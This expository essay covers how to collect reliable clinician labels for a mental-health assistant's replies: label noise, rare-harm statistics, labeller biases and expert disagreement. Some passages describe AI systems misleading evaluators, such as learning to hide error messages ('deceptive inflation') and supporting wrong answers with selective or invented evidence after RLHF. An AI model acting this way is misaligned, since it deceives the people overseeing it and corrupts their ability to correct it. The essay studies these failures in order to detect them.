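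Searching for cases on which classifiers disagree fails when they all miss the same kind of case. Saunders and colleagues proposed calling the human back only when the agent approached an unfamiliar situation. They pointed out that this leaves the original problem unsolved, because whatever decides when to ask must not miss any new catastrophe. Ziegler and colleagues tried to automate the search by training a language model to write examples on which two classifiers disagreed. The classifiers often disagreed because one gave a false positive rather than because the other had missed an injury, and the model kept producing similar examples.

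Adversarial search by people can reach the blind spots. A clinician can play a user who believes they have a divine mission and see how the assistant responds, without waiting for the one real reply in 100,000. Clinicians need to steer the search towards gaps, or they may keep finding variations on the same failure. They could start by listing the kinds of delusion they know from practice, such as persecutory, grandiose and erotomanic (the belief that someone is in love with the patient), and counting the bad and acceptable replies they have labelled for each. They should next search the kinds where either count is close to zero. Several people should do this, including some who are not clinicians, since Redwood's researcher found in an hour the kind of failure that its contractors had rarely found.

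None of these searches completely replaces random selection. Random replies give the classifier examples of ordinary acceptable replies, which helps to keep false positives down, and they can reveal common faults that nobody thought to look for. The company should record each reply's chance of selection. If the clinicians read half of the screened replies and 1% of the others, each labelled reply stands for 2 replies in the first group and 100 in the second, and the company can use those weights to correct the imbalance. Chae and colleagues chose the probabilities to make an overall estimate as precise as possible. For housing placements, their method matched the precision of random labelling with 26–31% fewer expert labels. Because it was designed to measure an outcome, the replies it would select may not be the most useful for training a classifier. The company can train on replies that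 the clinicians elicited themselves, but it must leave them out of any estimate of how often the assistant goes wrong, because they could not have been selected from real traffic.

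## Mistakes in the labels

A well-chosen reply can still get the wrong label. A clinician may click the wrong button, skim the conversation, or never see the part of it that mattered. In each case there is a right answer, the verdict she would give with the full record and enough time, and the label misses it. (Clinicians who would still disagree under those conditions are a different problem.)

The harm a mistake does depends on whether it follows a pattern. A *random error*, such as a misclick, is unrelated to the content of the reply or to other labellers' mistakes. A *systematic error* recurs on the same kind of reply, often for every labeller, as when warm wording makes bad advice look acceptable. Collecting more labels gradually overcomes random errors but not systematic ones, which the new labels repeat.

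### What random errors cost

Suppose the clinicians' verdicts are reversed at random on a share e of replies, and a candidate rule is truly wrong on a share R. The rule disagrees with a label either when the label is right and the rule wrong, or when the label is wrong and the rule right. The total rate of disagreement is therefore

(1 - e)R + e(1 - R) = e + R(1 - 2e)

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses this equation to explain a result that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988. Random errors raise every rule's disagreement rate but leave the rules in the same order, so the best rule still fits the labels best. However, they multiply the gap between any two rules by 1 - 2e. Suppose the evidence rule is truly wrong on 5% of replies and the instruction rule on 25%:

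| Error rate in the labels | Evidence rule disagrees on | Instruction rule disagrees on | Gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 1 × |
| 10% | 14% | 30% | 16 points | 1.6 × |
| 40% | 41% | 45% | 4 points | 25 × |

Chance variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, so if the error rate is e, the company needs about 1/(1 - 2e)² times as many labels to see a gap that is 1 - 2e times as wide just as clearly. At an error rate of 50%, the labels are random and no number of them is enough.

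Angluin and Laird's theorem also gives an absolute number. Suppose a learner chooses among N rules, one of which is correct, and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. It will have probability at least 1 - δ of picking a rule that is wrong on less than a share ε of cases if the number of labels is at least

2 ln(2N/δ) / [ε²(1 - 2e)²]

With 1,000 rules, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, about 3,300 labels are enough at an error rate of 10%, and about 53,000 at 40%. Fewer may be enough, and Laird proved a tighter bound. A real classifier chooses among far more than 1,000 rules, but Diochnos notes that the number of labels depends on the error rate in the same way.

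In the test of the written rule, the clinicians gave the same verdict both times on 92% of replies. If all the changes were random slips, the two verdicts differed whenever exactly one was a slip. With a slip rate of e, that gives 2e(1 - e) = 0.08, so e is about 4%. At that rate, the company would need only about 1.2 times as many labels as it would without slips.

When errors are random and new replies are plentiful, training gains more from labelling new replies once each than from having three clinicians label each reply and taking the majority verdict. If each clinician is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But the company pays for three labels per reply, so by the formula it would need about 3.4 times as many labels as with perfect labelling, compared with 1.6 times as many if it labelled each reply once. The calculation changes for bad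 replies, which are not plentiful.

Clinicians are also more likely to mislabel difficult replies than easy ones. Diochnos describes a model of this, *Massart noise*, in which each example has its own error rate but every rate stays below one half. The correct rule is then still expected to disagree with the labels least often. But if clinicians mislabel one kind of reply more than half the time, a rule that repeats their mistake fits the labels better than the correct rule, and extra labels only strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule.

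### Why rare harms are different

If 100 of 100,000 replies are bad, a clinician who misses 20% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 80 bad replies and 999 acceptable ones. Only about 7% of her 1,079 flags are right. She is a careful labeller by most standards, with 99% of her verdicts correct, but a classifier trained on her flags to recognise bad replies would learn mostly from acceptable ones.

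Suppose a second clinician with the same error rates also reads every reply, and the company counts a reply as bad only if both flag it. If their mistakes are independent, both flag 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the bad replies but only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the acceptable ones. As a result, 86% of the replies they both flag are bad, but the company misses 36% of the bad replies.

| How the company decides that a reply is bad | Bad replies caught | Acceptable replies flagged | Flags that are right |
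|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician flags it | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| Either of two flags it, independent mistakes | 96 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both flag it, independent mistakes | 64 | 10 | 86% |
| Both flag it, a tenth of wrong flags shared | 64 | 108 | 37% |
| Both flag it, all mistakes shared | 80 | 999 | 7% |

The improvement from the second reading depends almost entirely on the two clinicians making their mistakes independently. If every clinician would wrongly flag the same 100 or so acceptable replies, perhaps because those replies mention the radiators in a way that looks like agreement, the share of flags that are correct falls from 86% to 37%. If the two clinicians make all the same mistakes, the second reading doesn't raise that share at all.

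The second clinician can read only the 1,079 replies that the first one flagged and get the same result as if she had read all 100,000. This takes about 36 hours instead of 3,300. She should read them mixed with unflagged replies and without seeing the first clinician's verdicts. Her review removes false positives but can't recover the 20 bad replies that the first clinician missed.

Wrong flags also distort any estimate of how common the fault is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relative error in the measured rate as approximately

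f/θ - (1 - r + f)

where f is the share of acceptable items wrongly flagged, θ the true base rate and r the share of bad items caught. Here it is 0.01/0.001 - 0.21 = 9.79, so the measured rate is nearly eleven times the true one. Catching every bad reply would make the overestimate slightly worse. Only fewer wrong flags would help.

When the company screens replies first, a much larger share of the clinician's flags are right. The screen described earlier would put about 215 bad replies among 5,000. The same clinician would flag 172 of these and about 48 acceptable ones, so 78% of her flags would be right. In a set where half the replies are bad, nearly all her flags would be right, but about one in six of the replies she marked acceptable would be bad. The company has to measure both error rates because their importance changes with the mix of replies.

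A labeller can flag the right proportion of items and still mislabel many of them. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested language models as labellers of tweets, 43% of which were hateful. A model called Zephyr flagged 43.0%, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The totals matched because the missed tweets and the wrongly flagged ones were about equal in number.

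### Labellers who expect to find nothing

The clinician's 20% miss rate would probably rise if bad replies became rarer. People tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. They have found it in baggage screening and radiology.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students practised with feedback, then sorted long blocks of images, knowing what share were cancerous. When the share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average.

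Majority voting made this worse. If each of three people has an independent chance p of being right, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 - p). This is 0.90 for p = 0.8, but 0.35 for p = 0.4. The students were right less than half the time on cancerous cells, and their miss rate rose as Epping and colleagues increased the number of votes from one to seven. At less extreme rates of 25% and 50%, voting reduced the misses.

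The researchers then tried ways to reduce misses on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. The platform also shows workers images with known answers and gives them feedback on those. The researchers made either 20% or 50% of these feedback images cancerous, and asked some workers for a yes or no and others for a probability. Workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half the feedback images were cancerous, and also when they gave probabilities.

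Correcting the probabilities afterwards also helped substantially, and image classifiers trained on the corrected labels were more accurate and better calibrated. The correction rescales the logarithm of the odds people gave to fit the images with known answers. For example, if replies that clinicians rate as 20% likely to be bad turn out to be bad half the time, the company should read 20% as 50%.

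The students weren't experts, and the lowest rate of cancerous cells they saw was 100 times the assistant's rate of bad replies. Still, clinicians who read unscreened traffic would go hours without seeing a bad reply, so the company should mix in known bad ones and say whether the clinicians caught them. Conversely, false alarms rose when most of the cells were cancerous, so a clinician who has spent the morning on replies to prompts meant to elicit bad ones may start flagging acceptable replies.

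### People who defend choices they did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that asking the clinicians to explain their labels would catch mistakes. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI replies and picked the better reply in each pair. They then saw their chosen reply on a new page and sometimes had to explain why they had picked it. In four of the 20 trials, the page secretly showed the reply they had rejected instead.

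People failed to notice the swap in 91% of the 200 swapped trials, and 39 of the 50 participants never noticed one. One participant, choosing between explanations of why people call Lucifer the "morning star", picked the one that mentioned the planet Venus. When shown the other reply instead, which said Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*, and had already found it in experiments with photographs of faces and with moral opinions.

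The experiment undermines explanations as a check on labels, since people can give a fluent reason for a label they never chose. It does not show that 91% of labels are arbitrary. The swap came after the choice, and nobody tested whether participants would have made the same choice again. The page also showed only one reply, with nothing to compare it with. In about a third of the swapped trials, the explanation fitted the reply the person had first chosen, so some trace of the original judgement remained. The participants were also online workers with no stake in the question.

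Asking the clinicians to justify their recorded verdicts might therefore not reveal that a software fault had reversed some of them. According to Wu, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings, went unnoticed until someone inspected the data by hand months after its release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. To check a label, the company should hide it and ask for a new verdict. The clinicians should also do their underlining as they give the verdict, not afterwards.

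The trained model's accuracy may not reveal reversed labels either. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in some of them. With 10% swapped, a small model's accuracy on correctly recorded test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it fell by 4.5.

This is what we would expect from Angluin and Laird's result, because random errors shrink the gaps between scores but keep their order. For the small model, the average difference between the two replies' scores halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. The company should therefore track the size of these differences as well as accuracy, although it needs a model trained on trusted labels for comparison.

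The result is reassuring only about random swaps. Both models lost nearly all of the signal when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the closest scores, but kept most of it when the swapped pairs were the 30% with the widest differences. Clinicians presumably err most often on close calls, so second readings are most useful for those pairs.

### Labellers who contradict themselves

If someone gives opposite verdicts on the same content, at least one verdict must be wrong, so some mistakes can be detected without knowing the right answer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such contradictions in two public datasets, PRISM (people's ratings of AI replies) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful various requests are). They used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by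 15 or more points out of 100. By this measure, 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

One person scored the same reply to "Hello" on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, though both asked for much the same thing in different words.

The 36% figure overstates the problem. It comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other, so different ratings could be correct. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, which is still a lot for a judgement about harm.

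People who contradicted themselves less also rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of requests. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room for contradiction, so the method may partly favour people who give high ratings. The researchers leave open whether removing the inconsistent people would improve a reward model. They also found that age, politics, personality and similar traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so the company couldn't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

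There is little reason to rate a greeting at 50 rather than 100, so the clinicians can mark such replies "not applicable". In the reactor case, the wording seems to have obscured what the person was asking for. The company can check whether wording also affects the clinicians' labels by giving each clinician a few pairs of replies that contain the same advice in different words.

A labelling project should also include hidden exact repeats. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a turn of phrase in research papers, gave each of its two annotators 80 of them. One kept the same label on 61 and the other on 67. One annotator changed to the label "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like random error. If nearly all the changes had gone one way, that would probably mean the annotator's standard had shifted.

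Repeating items didn't reveal every problem. The other annotator labelled 5.6% of one group of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate was steady within each batch. The items were in random order, so the change affected every kind of item alike. If the clinicians labelled all the replies about persecution in March and all those about divine missions in April, a similar change would look like a difference between the two kinds of delusion.

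### Seeing only part of what happened

An attentive, consistent clinician can still be wrong because the evidence is missing from the transcript. Suppose the assistant sets a 2 a.m. reminder on a user's phone, telling the user to write down the messages from the radiators. The transcript shows only "I've set a reminder for tonight", and the clinician assumes the reminder is to wind down before bed. Every clinician who reads the transcript could make the same mistake, so asking three of them won't help.

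Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does with such labels. They assume that people judge a case by averaging over what they think may have happened. Say a reply with no reminder is worth 0.5, a harmless reminder raises this to 1, and a harmful one lowers it to -3. A clinician who is 90% sure that the unseen reminder is harmless values the reply at

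0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-3) = 0.6

She gives the harmful reminder this value too, because the two look identical to her. Training therefore rewards both equally, and more than a reply with no reminder, however many labels she provides.

If she were more suspicious and only 80% sure that the reply was harmless, she would value it at 0.2, and training would discourage harmless reminders too. The assistant could get the full value by printing all the details of every reminder, but a frightened user may not want to read them.

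Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while a person reads the log. If the person is too trusting, the assistant learns to hide error messages, which they call *deceptive inflation*. If the person is too suspicious, it learns to produce long logs that the person would rather not see, which they call *overjustification*. They prove that when what a person sees depends only on what happened, a policy that is best according to the labels but not in reality must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy. "Deceptive" here describes the effect on the labeller and doesn't require the system to intend anything.

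One remedy is to interpret each label according to what the labeller believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand that stopped in front of a ball. On video, the hand sometimes seemed to be holding the ball, and people approved. If the developers know what those people believed, they can treat the approval as support for grasping the ball rather than for hovering in front of it.

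In Lang and colleagues' small simulations, a learner given the labeller's exact beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the beliefs weren't enough, because two very different sets of values would have produced the same labels. Real developers would know a labeller's beliefs only roughly.

More simply, the company can show the clinicians the reminders, along with anything else the assistant did and what it said on earlier evenings. If that takes too long for every reply, it can do so for a few hundred chosen at random from those the clinicians have already judged from the transcript alone. If 12 verdicts then change from acceptable to bad and only one changes the other way, the clinicians were probably missing relevant information, since random slips would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. If all 12 replies involve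 reminders, the company knows to add reminders to the page. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining a few labels based on full information with many cheaper ones.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Sometimes the labeller has all the relevant information, but the reply makes the mistake hard to see. The assistant might suggest keeping a log of the messages and add that therapists often ask their clients to keep diaries. The claim about therapists is true, and it makes the advice sound like good practice. A clinician with two minutes to review the whole conversation could easily miss the mistake.

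Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training a model can make people miss its mistakes more often. They gave people a few minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about a long passage or programs it had written, then compared these judgements with known correct answers. After training on a reward meant to reflect human approval, the model was right hardly more often than before, but people accepted its wrong answers more often. On the reading questions, it had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

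Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which reports what they consider major bugs in its code. In the full article on ICLR Blogposts, they explain that the reward model for the reading questions was never given the passage, so it could reward answers that sounded right but couldn't check them against the text. The model being trained was given so little of the passage that it usually couldn't have worked out the answer either.

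When they supplied the full text, used a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of correctness. They tested only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect. The two experiments suggest that an assistant gains more from being persuasive when the feedback can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones than when it can. The sign of this problem is that approval rises from one version of the assistant to the next while verdicts from slow, fully informed readings stay the same. Collecting more labels made in the same two minutes won't help, but giving labellers more time might, as might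 giving them the sources behind the assistant's claims or an AI system that points out possible faults.

### Fatigue and surface cues

Tired labellers may stop judging each case separately. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) looked for this in the order in which three annotators submitted their labels. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the first batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth or seventh. Two annotators also had more runs of five or more, mainly in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

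Even a perfect labeller will produce long runs of the same label when bad replies are rare. If replies come in random order, the runs will average 2 when half the replies are bad, and about 12 in the screened set, where about 4% are bad. The company should compare each clinician's runs with the average expected for that batch, and check whether they lengthen through the day. Shorter sessions are the obvious remedy, and clinicians should relabel the replies from the end of a bad session.

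Fatigue can also produce errors that clinicians share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress or distressing material may shift many labellers' preferences in the same direction, and averaging would not remove such a shift. They propose ways to test this but report no results. The concern is reasonable for clinicians who read frightened users' messages all day, and it is a reason to have a clinician who is fresh to the work label some of the same replies.

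Someone short of time or attention may also judge by surface cues such as length, confidence or a warm tone. Models can do the same. When Wu swapped half of the training labels, so that they carried no information about which reply was better, the reward model still tended to score longer replies higher (a rank correlation of 0.39).

To test whether tone is affecting the clinicians' judgement, the company can take replies they have already judged and change only the tone. It might rewrite both the suggestion of a log and a good answer about sleep in a cold, clipped style. If the clinicians now reject only the log, which they used to accept, its warm tone was probably affecting their judgement. If they reject both, they may be penalising coldness, which could be a legitimate objection in this setting. Asking about the tone and the advice separately would show which one they object to.

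### Finding the wrong labels

If 4% of the labels were slips, about 200 of the company's 5,000 labels would be wrong. Rereading all of them at two minutes each would take 167 hours. A classifier can narrow the search. The engineers divide the labelled replies into ten parts, train the classifier on nine and predict the labels in the tenth, and repeat this until every reply has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it. The clinicians then reread the replies where the prediction and the label differ, starting with those where the classifier was most confident.

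If there are 600 of these, and they include 150 of the 200 mistakes, the clinicians would find three quarters of the mistakes in 20 hours. This can be well worth the time. Saunders and colleagues, for example, cut their agent's death rate twentyfold by correcting old labels.

When clinicians reread replies whose labels disagree with the classifier's predictions, they should see neither the old label nor the prediction. The engineers should mix in some replies on which the two agreed, so that the clinicians can't assume every reply is in doubt. Rereading only the disagreements also moves the labels towards the classifier's predictions, including its mistakes, and makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. The engineers can estimate how many errors remain from the errors the clinicians find in the replies on which label and prediction agreed.

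This method finds random slips well but often misses systematic errors. If the clinicians regularly pass replies that mention therapists' diaries, the classifier learns to pass those replies too, so its predictions match the labels and nobody rechecks them. Hidden repeats also miss these errors, because the clinicians will probably make the same mistake twice.

To find systematic errors, the company needs some verdicts made under better conditions. It could take 300 of the labelled replies, including every kind of delusion, and have clinicians judge them again with the full record and no time limit. If the new verdicts differ from the old ones mostly in one direction and on one kind of reply, the clinicians should relabel all the replies of that kind under the same conditions. If the company adds the correct labels but leaves the old mistakes in place, the classifier will learn from two contradictory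 standards.

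## Experts who disagree

Clinicians can label the same reply in opposite ways even when they have all read the whole conversation carefully and made no mistakes. Suppose the assistant asks the user with the radiators what time the messages come. One clinician marks the reply as acceptable, because a therapist might ask the same thing to learn how much of the night the messages take up. Another marks it as bad, because the user will now lie awake listening for them.

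### Telling disagreement from error

To find out whether two clinicians really disagree, the company can have them relabel the same replies a few weeks later without seeing any earlier labels. A clinician who changes her label probably made a mistake or found the case borderline. If both repeat their original labels, they are probably applying different rules.

The second labels also show how much of the disagreement is due to slips. The clinicians repeated their own verdicts on 92% of replies, so two clinicians with the same standard and the same rate of random slips should also agree on about 92%. If their standards differ on a share d of replies, they will agree on

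0.92(1 - d) + 0.08d = 0.92 - 0.84d

because when their standards differ, they give the same label only if exactly one of them slips. If the two clinicians agree on 80% of replies, d is about 14%.

A clinician can also be consistently mistaken, for example because she never sees the reminders that the assistant sets. An interviewer should show both clinicians the full record and ask each what would change her mind. If one says she hadn't realised something, the disagreement was about the facts. If they agree on the facts and still differ, the interviewer can write down the rule each seems to be following and check it by predicting her verdicts on new replies, since people can fluently explain choices they never made.

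### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured how much psychiatrists agree about replies like the assistant's. The researchers wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as suicide, delusions and eating disorders, and had four language models answer each one. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising on examples. Each then rated all 360 replies on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

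The researchers' main measure of agreement was the *intraclass correlation coefficient*. Scores vary partly because the replies differ and partly because the raters differ or make mistakes. The coefficient estimates the share of the variation that comes from the replies. It is 1 if the raters all agree on every reply's score, and close to 0 if the scores depend almost entirely on who gave them and on chance. Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor agreement.

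| Factor | Reliability of one rating | A's average | B's average | C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
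| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every scale runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. Psychiatrist C gave the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy but the highest on both harm scales. Jafari and colleagues take C's harm scores to mean that C saw more danger than the others, but by their own rubric C saw the least. The company couldn't correct C's scores by adding a constant to all of them.

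Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the area where the psychiatrists disagreed most, and 7 of the 10 most disputed replies concerned one or the other. However, average disagreement was about as high for hallucinations and delusions. The psychiatrists' scores for replies about hallucinations were on average 0.602 points from the mean of the three, compared with 0.598 for suicide, 0.566 for self-harm, 0.564 for delusions and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

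In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described three outlooks. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed it if it could not. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and so failed replies that were safe but cold. Psychiatrist C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, which the model can't know, and wanted the model to be explicit about its limits.

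The effect was clearest on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly stated that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A had given a 4.

### How much the low scores prove

The study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, so their disagreements could reflect either schools of thought or personal habits. Each psychiatrist also rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent each one's ratings were. C's scores for boundaries are too regular to be slips, but some of the other disagreement may well be random.

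The coefficient can also be low because the replies are too similar. If every reply deserved a 4 or a 5, three raters who never differed by more than a point could still have a coefficient near zero, since the replies themselves would vary little. The average harm scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.78. The low coefficients on those scales therefore show that the psychiatrists ranked mostly harmless replies differently, but they might still agree about a plainly dangerous one.

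The rubric probably caused some of the disagreement too. Scores for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists seem to have made one overall judgement of risk and entered it twice. On boundaries, the rubric describes a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 as one that clearly states the model's role and recommends professional care. A reply that recommends a psychiatrist but has no disclaimer partly fits both descriptions. The company could ask separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care. A and C would probably agree on both answers, which would leave only the question of whether a missing disclaimer is a fault.

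The psychiatrists also had no history of the user, whom they never saw. B said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Clinicians who read whole conversations have less to imagine, but they may still disagree. Jafari and colleagues note that trials of the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses found chance-corrected agreement ranging from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

### Evidence from other panels

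Clinicians can agree much better than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk, with three clinicians on each. Their agreement was 0.77 on *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative below that. All three gave the same rating 75% of the time. Agreement on Jafari and colleagues' eight factors ranged from -0.203 to 0.209 on a version of the same measure.

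Bentley and colleagues' clinicians read whole conversations and filled in a form with 30 specific items. They trained together beforehand and received feedback after every 30 conversations. They all worked for one company, which Bentley and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated their agreement. When two clinicians disagreed, they most often split between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", because a different answer to a single item could move a rating from one extreme to the other.

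Specific criteria and discussion don't always produce this much agreement. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 11 rounds of review with clinicians to refine 22 criteria for chatbots' replies to teenagers. Ten clinicians from various specialties then rated 30 simulated conversations, and their alpha was 0.55. Sessions to align their ratings helped, but the clinicians still disagreed about, for example, whether a chatbot should probe for risks or avoid raising worries the teenager hadn't mentioned.

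Neither study compared agreement before and after discussion, so they don't show how much discussion contributes to agreement. The company could measure this by having its clinicians label 100 replies separately, discuss their differences, and then label 100 new ones separately. If they agree more on the new replies, they have probably come to share a rule. Jafari and colleagues warn that long discussion may produce conformity instead, so the clinicians should label more replies alone a few weeks later.

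Raw agreement percentages can mislead because they include agreement by chance. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental-health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reported that experts rating the replies agreed 71–77% of the time. If two experts each marked half the replies as bad at random, they would agree 50% of the time, so 75% would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each marked only 10% as bad, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and 75% would be worse than chance.

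Larger groups also disagree. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. The majority verdict of the other 104 differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4% only the crowd did.

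The crowd may have been less worried than the experts. Or the majority rule may have hidden some of the crowd's worries, since a conversation that 45% of people considered unsafe would count as safe under it. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from mistakes and poor task design.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites content moderation research in which, on average, over a third of labellers disagreed with a verdict that a comment was toxic, even after correcting for random error. It argues that much of this disagreement can't be removed, because people differ about what counts as harassment.

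### A reply rated 1, 1 and 5

Suppose three clinicians rate the question about when the messages come. Their scale runs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous), the reverse of Jafari and colleagues' scale. Two of them give the question a 1 and the third gives it a 5. All three keep their ratings after a delay and an interview.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.33, or mildly harmful | None of the clinicians thinks this |
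| Majority | Harmless | The objection disappears |
| Block if anyone objects | Blocked | Becomes stricter with every clinician added |
| Model each clinician separately | Predicted ratings of 1, 1 and 5 | Someone still has to choose between them |
| Refer to a clinical lead | Whatever the lead decides | Depends on one person's judgement |

A model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average rating, here (1 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2.33. It will give almost the same score to a slightly clumsy reply that the clinicians rated 2, 2 and 3, so it can't distinguish a disputed reply from a mediocre one. If the company uses these scores to train the assistant, the training will favour a vague reply that all three clinicians rated 2 over a question that two of them consider harmless. The assistant could therefore learn to be evasive, although no clinician asked for that.

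A bigger panel makes the average more stable without solving this problem. If one rating has reliability R, the average of k ratings has reliability

kR / (1 + (k - 1)R)

R was 0.087 for boundaries, so a panel would need 32 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues would call excellent. A second panel of 32 would then produce much the same scores, but each score would still be a compromise between psychiatrists who require a disclaimer and those who don't.

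A majority vote at least produces a verdict that some of the clinicians hold. It may also match the better-qualified rater's judgement. In Bentley and colleagues' study, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation, and the psychologist was outvoted in only 7 of 113 two-to-one splits. But the verdict can depend on whom the company happened to hire. If a third of all clinicians would object to the question about timing, a majority of a random panel of three would object to it 26% of the time.

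Blocking a reply whenever any expert objects protects users from a danger that only one expert recognises. But even if only 5% of clinicians would object to a reply, the chance that at least one does rises from 14% with three clinicians to 64% with twenty. The chance that someone objects by mistake also rises with the number of clinicians, so the company should get a blind second reading before it acts on a lone objection. It should also decide in advance which objections can block a reply. If a score of 2 for boundaries had been enough to block a reply, C alone would have blocked 92% of the replies in Jafari and colleagues' study.

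Gordon and colleagues' method, *jury learning*, keeps the clinicians' views separate. It trains a model to predict how each labeller would rate a new example, and the developer chooses what kinds of people sit on a "jury". The software picks matching labellers, predicts and combines their ratings, and repeats this with different jurors. When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxic comments, their choices changed 14% of the verdicts. The method's predictions of individual jurors' ratings had an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

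On the disputed question, a jury with two seats for the third clinician's outlook would reverse the majority verdict. Jury learning makes the choice of experts explicit, but the company still has to make it. The company would also need enough labels from each clinician to predict her verdicts, and with only three clinicians, it would have few jurors to choose from.

Sometimes one expert knows more about the case. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four teachers who were each reliable on different parts of a task. In one task, the trained agent's average reward was 259 when the teacher was chosen at random and 890 when the most reliable teacher was asked each time. They assumed that each question had a right answer and that the system knew which teacher was best placed to give it. If the third clinician is the only one who regularly treats psychosis, that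 is a good reason to give her 5 more weight. Weighting by expertise doesn't help when equally experienced clinicians disagree about what the assistant should be for.

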